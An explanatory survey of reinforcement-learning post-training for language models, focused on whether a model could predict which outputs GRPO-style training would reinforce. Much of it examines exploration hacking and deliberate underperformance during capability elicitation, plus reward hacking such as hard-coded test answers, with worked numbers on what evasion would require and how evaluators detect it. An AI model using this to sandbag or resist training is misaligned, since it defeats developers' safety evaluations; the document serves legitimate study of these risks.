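# Predicting which actions a reward signal or grader would reinforce

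## What does it mean for a reward signal to reinforce an action?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to imitate text. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers rely on this training to make models good at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools. They also use it to shape how a model behaves towards people and, before some releases, to find out how dangerous a model could become.

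All of these uses assume that the model makes an honest attempt at each task. AI safety researchers have asked what would happen if a model instead chose its attempts based on how training would change it. Such a model would have to predict which of its outputs training would strengthen. Whether language models can do this depends first on how training turns a score into a change in the model.

### One step of training

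*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four stages. The training program picks a prompt from a dataset. The model writes a response. A grader, which can be a program, another network or a person, gives the response a numerical reward. The algorithm then updates the model's parameters to favour responses with higher rewards.

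In the second stage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different attempt each time. One complete attempt, including its reasoning and any tool use, is called a rollout.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a first training run in which each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over that run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers never showed the model a worked solution during the run, so it learned only from its own attempts and their scores.

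### From a score to an advantage

A raw reward does not settle whether a rollout becomes more or less likely. A score of 0.6 is good if the model's other attempts get 0.3 and poor if they get 0.9. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the result of that comparison is the rollout's advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt and uses the group itself as the standard:

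advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes the rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage's magnitude, the stronger the update.

Take a group of eight rollouts on one mathematics problem, four of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, if one divides by the group size as *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) does. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight, a common convention for samples, arrives at about ±0.94. The signs stay the same.)

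If all eight solutions are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong, and in both cases the reward does not change the model. Many versions of GRPO also include a separate penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. When the scores are equal, only that penalty contributes to the update.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising as the model improved, so more and more of each batch contributed nothing to training. The developers changed the program to discard prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong and to keep sampling until the batch was full. With this change, the last of several, the model's AIME score went from 42 to 50.

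The formula also discards the scale of the reward. *DAPO* used a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In a group of eight with four of each, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are also +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as depending entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. A lone success in a group of eight therefore gets a larger advantage than each success in a group of eight with four. Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation, which changes the advantages' sizes but not their signs.

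The basic version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model tries a geometric approach, abandons it, then solves the problem by algebra, the update makes both the geometry and the algebra more probable. The effects on the two differ only over many rollouts. Updates lower the probability of a habit that appears equally in passing and failing attempts about as often as they raise it, while a habit that tends to accompany success becomes more probable overall. So when researchers say that a reward reinforces an action, and the action is a strategy or habit, they mean that rollouts containing it have a positive advantage on average.

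Each update is also small. In GRPO, moving a token's probability past a set limit in one round of updates brings no further gain in the training objective. *DAPO* calculates that, under a common setting of that limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before reaching it.

### What does the grading

The simplest grader is an exact-match checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one. *DeepSeek-R1* required the model to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so the program could find it. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its problems so that every answer was a whole number, because a program easily misreads formulas. For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. Rewards from fixed checks like these are called verifiable rewards.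 A plain check of this sort doesn't measure how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers have long used reward models, networks that learn from preference judgements to give any text a numerical score. A known weakness is that, after long training against a reward model, a model tends to produce outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek cited this reward hacking as its reason for not using reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the final stage of training *DeepSeek-R1* it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

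A newer option is the AI judge, a language model prompted to score outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using rubric scores to extend reinforcement learning to medicine and science, where many questions have no single checkable answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the score is calculated. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and the judge answers yes or no to whether each one applies. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked yes, divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

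Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for urging the patient to see a doctor, 3 for naming the likely cause, and −4 for recommending a wrong dose. A response that urges the visit but gets the dose wrong earns (5 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.125. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another convention, under which avoiding a fault earns points and the total runs from 0 to 1. The same response then earns 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42. For any one rubric, the second score is the first multiplied by one constant and added to another. GRPO cancels both constants, so a model would receive the same advantages under either convention.

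*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how one large developer combines these graders. DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train specialist models, which it then merges into one. Rules and test cases grade tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and replaces the older kind of reward model that outputs only a score.

The reward depends on the verdict of the grader in use, which may not match the quality of the work. Plesner and colleagues trained the same small model on medical questions under a range of AI judges, then had three stronger models score the results. Training under GPT oss 20B led to a final score of 0.37 and training under Grok 4.20 led to 0.46, even though GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the stronger models' verdicts. The experiment does not isolate the cause. One possible explanation the researchers raise is that agreement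 was counted criterion by criterion, which doesn't measure whether two judges would give competing responses the same relative advantages. A developer or model trying to predict what training will reinforce therefore has to predict the verdicts of the specific grader in use.

### Holding back on purpose

Predicting what a reward signal will reinforce is a pressing question when reinforcement learning is used for capability elicitation, which means training or prompting a model to find out the most it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone could download and retrain. They used reinforcement learning to push the model as far as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The results stayed below those of o3, an existing OpenAI model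 that the company had not classed as high-risk in either field, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

That reasoning is sound only if training brings out the abilities a model already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this assumption on models trained to show certain abilities only when a password appeared in the prompt. Training on a few good demonstrations usually brought the abilities back. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only judge answers, reinforcement learning also often worked, though somewhat less reliably.

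Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces. Clay and colleagues showed this with a deliberately trivial task in which a model had to produce one particular film quotation and was rewarded only for the complete line. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, and neither did models in which the researchers had first suppressed the line to almost nothing. These models failed because successes were too rare for the algorithm to find, not because they were hiding anything. Clay and colleagues report that giving partial credit for near misses can get around this problem.

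A capable model might deliberately avoid producing the behavior that training is meant to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration, the range of things it tries, during reinforcement learning in order to influence the outcome of training. The formal definition has two conditions. First, on a meaningful share of the training prompts, the model almost never produces the kind of rollout that the developers hope to reinforce. Second, the model could produce such rollouts, as shown by its doing so on a similar prompt or after a slight change to its parameters.

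Neither condition depends on what the model knows. A password-locked model could satisfy both at the start of its training without representing anything about rewards, since it merely imitates a weaker model until the password appears. The word "strategically" in the informal definition adds the requirement of a forecast. Suppose a model holds back one approach to a problem to keep training from strengthening it. This makes sense only if the model expects the approach to score above the average of its group. Training would not strengthen an approach that scored at the average, and it would make one that scored below the average rarer. If the model got the sign of the advantage wrong, holding the approach back would prevent the very weakening it wanted.

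A model can hack exploration by deliberately failing at everything, which Jang and colleagues call complete under-exploration. This takes less foresight than failing selectively, but the model still has to predict what the grader will count as failure. It is also conspicuous, because the reward curve stays flat, as though the training run had not worked. In partial under-exploration, the model lets its reward rise but avoids one kind of high-scoring rollout. This requires a much finer forecast, because the model has to distinguish the outputs it means to withhold from others that also score well.

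*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that training makes deliberate underperformance significantly harder. The group comparison is one reason to agree, because if seven rollouts in a group fail as planned and the eighth succeeds by accident, the update pushes the model towards the eighth.

Jang and colleagues break exploration hacking into five components, each of which depends on the ones before it. Predicting which actions would be reinforced belongs to the third, strategic reasoning capability, which they describe as combining knowledge of the training process with an understanding of which actions yield high reward. The other four are training awareness (the model recognises that its outputs receive scores and that the scores change it), strategic reasoning propensity (it tends to reason about this), strategic action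 propensity (it acts on the plan) and RL resistance (the plan survives training and has the intended effect).

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow particular strategies of underperformance, and some of these models then withstood reinforcement learning meant to bring out the hidden ability. This is evidence about the fifth component but little evidence about the third, because the researchers chose the strategies and the models did not have to work out what the grader would reward. Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models without this fine-tuning, and concluded that these were limited more by their propensity to act than by their capability for strategic reasoning. But explicit reasoning about suppressing exploration appeared in those tests when the models had enough information about their training context, from either the instructions or the task environment. The tests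 therefore don't show how well a model can forecast its rewards without being given that information.

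## What would a model have to predict, and how accurately?

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. A program that compiles but fails the tests therefore earns 0.5. If none of the other seven programs in its group of eight compile, its advantage is about +2.65, and training makes it more likely. If one of the other seven passes the tests and the remaining six compile but fail, the same program's advantage is about −0.38, and training makes it less likely.

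To predict what training will strengthen, a model has to predict the sign of the advantage, which depends on more than the raw reward. This matters less under a pass/fail check, where a success can't have a negative advantage and a failure can't have a positive one. A model that can predict the verdict then only needs to predict whether the group will contain both outcomes. Under a graded score, the same answer can have a positive or negative advantage, depending on the other scores in its group.

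Whether training reinforces a strategy or habit depends on its average advantage over many rollouts. Suppose a model sometimes tries to solve a problem with geometry, which works 60% of the time, and sometimes with algebra, which works 80% of the time. Training makes geometry rarer even though it usually earns the full reward, because its success rate is below the average of the groups it appears in.

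Withholding a method also changes the average against which the other methods are compared. If a model uses three methods equally often, with success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, the average is 50% and the middle method gains nothing overall. If the model stops using the best method, the average of the other two is 35%, and training starts to strengthen the middle one. The model would therefore have to forecast the groups of attempts that its own withholding produces.

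The outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose an answer scores 0.6 on a rubric, and each of the other seven attempts is equally likely to score 0.3 or 0.9. The answer's advantage is positive if at least four of the seven score 0.3, which happens half the time. Even with perfect knowledge of the grader, a model couldn't predict the sign for a single group better than chance here.

### The grader, the model and the update

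The forecast draws on three kinds of knowledge: what the grader accepts, what the model itself can produce, and how the update assigns credit.

Predicting what a grader will accept is different from judging whether an answer is correct. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) defines a capability that models can learn during reinforcement learning, and lists assessing whether a task is correct separately from predicting what the reward will accept. In their experiments, Deng and colleagues deliberately left a flaw that let some wrong programs earn the full reward. A model that judged only correctness would have predicted failure for programs that training went on to reinforce.

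A model also has to know its own usual performance, because its other attempts set the baseline. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the GRPO advantage under a pass/fail check as a function of p, the model's success rate on the prompt. A success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At a success rate of 10%, a success gets +3 and a failure gets −0.33. At 90%, they get +0.33 and −3. The success rate changes during training, so a forecast goes out of date. An answer that beats the model's average early in a run can fall below it later. A model could also be good at predicting how often it succeeds but bad at judging whether a particular answer is right, or the reverse.

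How training affects each part of a rollout depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. Under basic GRPO this is simple to predict, because every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) points out that this is coarse for agents that take many actions in one rollout. In one programming setup it cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one wrong tool call on the third turn ruins the task, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

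Zhang collected 56 papers that propose ways to assign credit, for example to single tokens, segments of reasoning or whole turns. Under a finer method, a model would have to predict the method's estimate of what each part contributed, and that estimate may be wrong. Zhang constructs a case in which nobody could tell from the recorded text, actions and rewards alone whether an action helped or hurt, because the records fit both accounts equally well.

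Penalties can also reverse the sign of an answer's advantage. *DAPO* penalizes answers longer than 16,384 tokens, with the penalty rising linearly to a full point at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns +1, so one that runs to 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. If the other answers in its group are six short correct ones and one short wrong one at −1, the group's average is about 0.69. The long answer's normalized advantage is then about −0.28, so training discourages it even though it is correct.

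Some methods also compare the content of the answers. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) adjusts the advantages so that a correct answer counts for more if its strategy is unusual and for less if its strategy is common. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a method called DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning. If seven of eight answers are near copies, each copy keeps one-seventh of its quality score and the eighth answer keeps all of its score. An unusual answer with a quality of 0.3 then scores higher than seven standard ones with a quality of 0.8, which drop to about 0.11 each. Rewards like these make it harder for a model to keep a good strategy rare, because they reinforce the strategy more strongly when it does appear.

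A task prompt need not mention any of these settings, so a model would have to infer them or know about common training methods from text it was trained on earlier.

### The cost of a mistake

Suppose a model tries to fail every attempt at a problem under a pass/fail check, but 1% of its rollouts succeed by mistake. The chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%. So about 7.7% of groups contain at least one success, and nearly all of those contain exactly one. In a group with exactly one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38.

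If only 0.1% of rollouts succeed by mistake, about 0.8% of groups contain a success, and the advantages in those groups are still +2.65 and −0.38. Making fewer mistakes makes the signal less frequent but not weaker. The reward never reinforces the planned failures, so the model learns only when a rollout succeeds by mistake.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long run. The table applies three error rates to a run of 5.3 million rollouts, with 512 per step, like DeepSeek-R1's first run. Each rate stays constant throughout the run.

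| Rollouts that succeed by mistake | Groups of eight with a success | Successes per step | Successes in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 5.1 | about 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5 | about 5,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.05 | about 530 |

Mistakes matter more in larger groups. In a group of sixteen, a 1% error rate puts a success in about 15% of groups, and a lone success has an advantage of about +3.87. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that small groups understate the advantage of a success on a hard problem. At a true success rate of 1%, a success would have an advantage of about +9.95 with unlimited rollouts, but it gets only about a quarter of that in a group of eight. Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 and found that more rollouts could make a rare exploit take over sooner.

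### How rare successes compound

The assumption of a constant error rate favors the model, because each update makes whatever led to the success slightly more likely. More of the later groups then contain a success, which leads to more updates in the same direction.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, shows this happening in a small model with about a billion parameters. The researchers asked the model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. The model used "midnight" in 1.56% of its stories at first and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

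How rare a behaviour can be before training fails to find it seems to depend on the task and the training settings. Prime Intellect concludes that training can find any behaviour whose probability isn't zero, but a few runs on single words can't establish that. Even a rate of 0.16% is about one story in 600, so with batches of 128, one would appear about every five steps. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation task, a model that started at about 0.5% never learned the line.

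Mroueh worked out where the compounding would end in an idealised version of GRPO that includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The success rate changes from one round to the next according to this rule:

new odds of success = original odds × exp(1 ÷ (β × s))

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards at the current success rate, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original success rate is 1%, the rate settles at about 3% with β = 5 and at almost 100% with β = 0.1. If the original rate is zero, it stays at zero. Real training raises the success rate less than the formula predicts. When Mroueh trained a small model on school mathematics with β = 0.1, its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data.

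A strong penalty can therefore stop the compounding, and competition from other rewards can delay it. In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with a visible reward for following writing rules. When the visible reward required satisfying every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, it took 38 steps for the model to use "silver" in half its responses. It took 77 steps when the visible reward was the average score on seven rules, which let the model improve steadily at the visible task.

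The limit on the size of each update is a weaker constraint. *DAPO* gives the usual limit as a factor of 1.2 per round. If a token's probability rose by that much every round, it would go from 1% to 50% in about 22 rounds.

The mistake also has to contain something the model can repeat. If the model guessed a number, the update reinforces that number on that question and probably little else, whereas solving the problem reinforces a method that may work on other questions too. Deng and colleagues saw a similar difference among exploits. Many of the wrong programs that earned the full reward were faulty attempts that happened to pass a weak check. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate training, possibly because hard-coding passes the check reliably.

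Timing is hard to predict even with data from real runs. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and noted the takeover time, when at least half of a model's rollouts exploited the flaw. A higher starting rate of exploitation did not reliably mean an earlier takeover, and repeats of the same run gave different times. When they used five runs to predict the median takeover time of five more runs with identical settings, the error averaged 23.5%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model reduced the error to 11.3%. The simulator used step-by-step records of earlier training, which a model partway through its own training would not normally have.

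### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

Developers also want to forecast how often a model will produce a behaviour that training could amplify, even when it's too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure this with importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They gave a model the opening words of a line of reasoning that was likely to end in an exploit and counted how often an exploit followed. They then scaled the result down according to how unlikely the model was to write that opening unprompted.

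Early in training, the estimates were far too low. For the first saved version of the model, the method estimated an exploit rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The estimated and sampled rates came within a factor of six only once exploits made up several percent of the samples, when they were common enough to count directly. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't certify that a training run is unlikely to produce reward hacking.

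The reason for the error also matters for a model's own forecasts. The researchers' openings steered the model into reasoning about how to exploit the test, but most early exploits involved no such reasoning. In one early version of the model, 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no words related to exploiting, compared with 16.7% of 192 in a later version. Exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate only later. A model that guarded only against strategies it recognised as routes to reward would miss the accidental exploits, which the grader rewards as much as planned ones.

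The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few saved versions of the model perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that did not. This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It covered only 16 cases, and eight of the ten in which the exploit did not become common came from models that had never trained on exploits. The researchers also trained the model to imitate examples rather than to earn rewards, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

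### Withholding too much

A model can also make the opposite error and hold back actions that it had no reason to hide. This is easy to do when only a small minority of actions need hiding. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible actions do, and the model correctly identifies 19 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It then holds back 68 actions, of which 49 are harmless. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce the number of harmless actions held back, but it would also let more of the 20 through, and even a rare slip gets a large advantage.

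An evaluator would see the harmless omissions as unexplained weakness. The model might do worse than an older model on related tasks, or fail at a step it completes easily in another setting. A model that forecasts poorly must therefore either show the ability during training or underperform so broadly that people notice.

### Would a crude rule do?

A model could underperform by following a rule such as "fail at this subject", which requires it to recognise the subject but not to predict how any particular answer will score. The password-locked models behaved in much this way. Underperformance is therefore not evidence that a model can predict its grader.

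Under a pass/fail check, a crude rule for failing works as long as the model never accidentally passes. Graded rewards make the rule much harder to follow, because the scores have to be equal, not just low. If seven bad answers score 0.05 and an eighth scores 0.10, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. With the reward that Deng and colleagues used, a model that failed every test would still be pushed towards programs that compile. A model following the rule would therefore have to fail equally badly every time, which requires some knowledge of the grader.

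A crude rule also makes selective hiding difficult. A model can use one to hide its ability in a whole subject, but this leaves an obvious gap. To hide one method while improving at the rest of the subject, it still needs a detailed forecast of its rewards. An evaluator could try to distinguish a rule from a forecast by changing the grader and keeping the subject the same. A model that follows a fixed rule should behave as before, while one that forecasts its rewards has a reason to change its behavior.

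### Reading a flat reward curve

When the average reward doesn't rise during training, the model may lack the ability, or may succeed too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it. The grader may also be rejecting correct answers. The exploration-hacking experiments of 2026 suggest that deliberate underperformance can also keep reinforcement learning from bringing out an ability. All four can produce the same reward curve. In Mroueh's experiment on school mathematics, questions that the model never got right at the start barely improved during training, and there was no reason to suspect that the model was underperforming deliberately.

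A flat curve at zero gives an upper bound on the model's success rate. If an evaluator sees no successes in 512 independent rollouts, the true rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 rollouts without a success. Both bounds apply only to what the model does on those prompts under those conditions, not to what it could do if it tried or if someone showed it how.

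The average can also hide updates to the model. A success rate of 1% looks like zero on most graphs, yet 7.7% of groups of eight are producing updates. An evaluator would learn more by also tracking the share of groups with unequal scores. If that share is zero, the reward isn't changing the model, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to help unless a success occurs by chance. Partial credit or a few good demonstrations might help. If the share is above zero but the curve stays flat for a long time, the model sometimes succeeds but training isn't making success more frequent. The successes may be lucky guesses, the penalty may be too strong, or something in the model may be resisting the updates. The evaluator would have to read the successful rollouts to find out which.

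## Can a model tell whether its answer will pass an automatic check?

Verifiable rewards should be the easiest kind to forecast, because a model training on mathematics or programming can usually predict that an answer key or a set of tests will decide its reward. It can still mispredict whether a particular answer will pass, since the answer may be wrong and the checking program also makes mistakes.

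Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and the check accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The chance of a pass is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

A model that equated passing with being correct would have forecast 0.7. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker errors, use a formula that shows how much self-knowledge is worth under an imperfect check. Applied to a model's forecast, it becomes:

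chance of a pass = false-pass rate + J × chance of being correct

A false pass is a wrong answer that the check accepts, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it rejects. J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so here it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence that the answer is correct therefore adds 7 points to the chance of a pass. If J were zero, knowing whether the answer was correct would not help predict the verdict.

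False passes are a particular problem for a model that fails on purpose. Even if all its answers are wrong, this check accepts a tenth of them, so about 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one pass.

### Calibration and discrimination

A set of forecasts is calibrated if the predicted chances match the actual pass rates, so that about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance pass. It discriminates well if passing answers get higher forecasts than failing ones, regardless of the exact numbers. The table shows two imaginary forecasters, each with only one of these properties.

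| Answer | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | pass | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | fail | 50% | 85% |
| 4 | fail | 50% | 80% |

Forecaster A is calibrated, since half of the answers pass, but its forecasts don't help in choosing between them. Forecaster B is badly overconfident but ranks the answers perfectly. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and B's is 1. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and A scores better (0.25) than B (0.34).

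Discrimination matters more for choosing what to withhold. Any cut-off between 85% and 90% on B's forecasts separates the passes from the failures, but no cut-off on A's forecasts does. A good ranking is also more useful than accurate percentages for predicting the signs of advantages, because advantages are relative.

A model needs good calibration to hit a target score below its true ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that an overconfident model would undershoot the target. Suppose a model predicts it will pass 73% of tasks but really passes 35%, and it aims to pass 50 out of 100. It would attempt about 68, fail the rest on purpose and pass about 24. Barkan and colleagues argue that an evaluator would probably notice an undershoot of the size their results imply.

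### What models know about their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested two ways of getting a forecast from models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one, a model answered a question and then judged how likely its answer was to be true. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct far more often than its answers overall. Its judgement improved when it saw several of its other attempts at the same question, though the gain was smaller for long answers such as programs.

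In the other design, the model forecast its success before answering. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share were correct. After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers added arithmetic, code and story completion to the training, its AUROC on school mathematics rose to 0.75. Calibration transferred less well. On story completion, the model trained only on trivia gave such uniformly low forecasts that its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

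Later researchers have used a model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes as it processes text, to predict whether it will succeed. They train a probe, a small predictor, on those activations while leaving the model unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations computed after the model read the question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so more accurately than the models' stated confidence. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), this kind of probe has more trouble with mathematics.

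The start of the reasoning provides further information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Among 412 attempts that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple classifier that read the question and the same 48 tokens as text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

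*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) comes closer to the forecast that would be needed for withholding, because its probe estimates expected reward during reinforcement learning. PPO uses a second network to make this estimate. In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with their target and an average error of 0.12. The probe used activations from the prompt and the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. None of seven more complex probes had a higher correlation, which suggests that a linear probe can extract most of the usable information.

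Most of these results compare answers to different questions, so a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions. If a model always solved half of its questions and never solved the other half, a probe that detected difficulty perfectly would have an AUROC of 1. Yet all attempts at a given question would score the same, so every advantage would be zero. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question, so it instead trains its probe to keep each prediction consistent with the next as the answer unfolds. Comparing passing and failing attempts at the same question would better test whether a probe can predict advantages. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports some signal in such comparisons, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

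A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe on labelled outcomes, and the model may have no mechanism for using the same activations when it generates an answer.

There is better evidence that models act on the forecasts they state. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Some models, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts after failing and earned more as a result. Most of that gain came from greater caution, and the models improved little at telling which contracts they could solve.

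### Forecasts on long tasks

Forecasting is harder when success depends on many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. For each task, one copy of a model wrote a patch (a set of code changes). Other copies forecast whether it would succeed, some from the task description and existing code, others after seeing the finished patch. These forecasters could read files but couldn't run the tests.

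| Model | Patches that passed | Average forecast after seeing the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were overconfident, and their forecasts barely separated passes from failures. Seeing the patch didn't help. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking patch made the models more confident and led them to give less weight to the task's difficulty. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between the two AUROC columns could be due to chance.

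Forecasts made partway through an attempt were little better. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17% between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, but it fell slightly more on tasks the model went on to solve.

These results also show that calibration is much easier to repair than the ability to tell a good patch from a bad one. A standard statistical rescaling cut the average calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, but it could not improve that ability because it keeps the forecasts in the same order.

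Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of this kind. They asked ten models to forecast whether they would succeed, after every tool call and again after the final submission. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step.

On long research tasks, where an agent searches for information and then writes an answer, models are much better at predicting whether they succeeded once they have finished. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence models stated at the last step, across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Signals from early in the attempt did not predict failure. One possible reason for the contrast with programming is that a research agent can check its answer against the sources it has found, while the coding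 agents had to predict the results of tests they couldn't see.

Pooling forecasts from different steps and tasks can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes scoring each step's forecast against the eventual outcome, and separating forecasting ability from the effects of task difficulty and how far along the attempt is.

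To estimate roughly what these AUROCs would mean for withholding, suppose the forecasts for passing and failing answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and a model withholds every answer whose forecast is above a cut-off low enough to include 95% of the passes. With an AUROC of 0.62, it would also withhold 89% of the failures, so the forecast would barely help it separate passes from failures. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold 57% of the failures. Withholding only 5% of them would require an AUROC of about 0.99.

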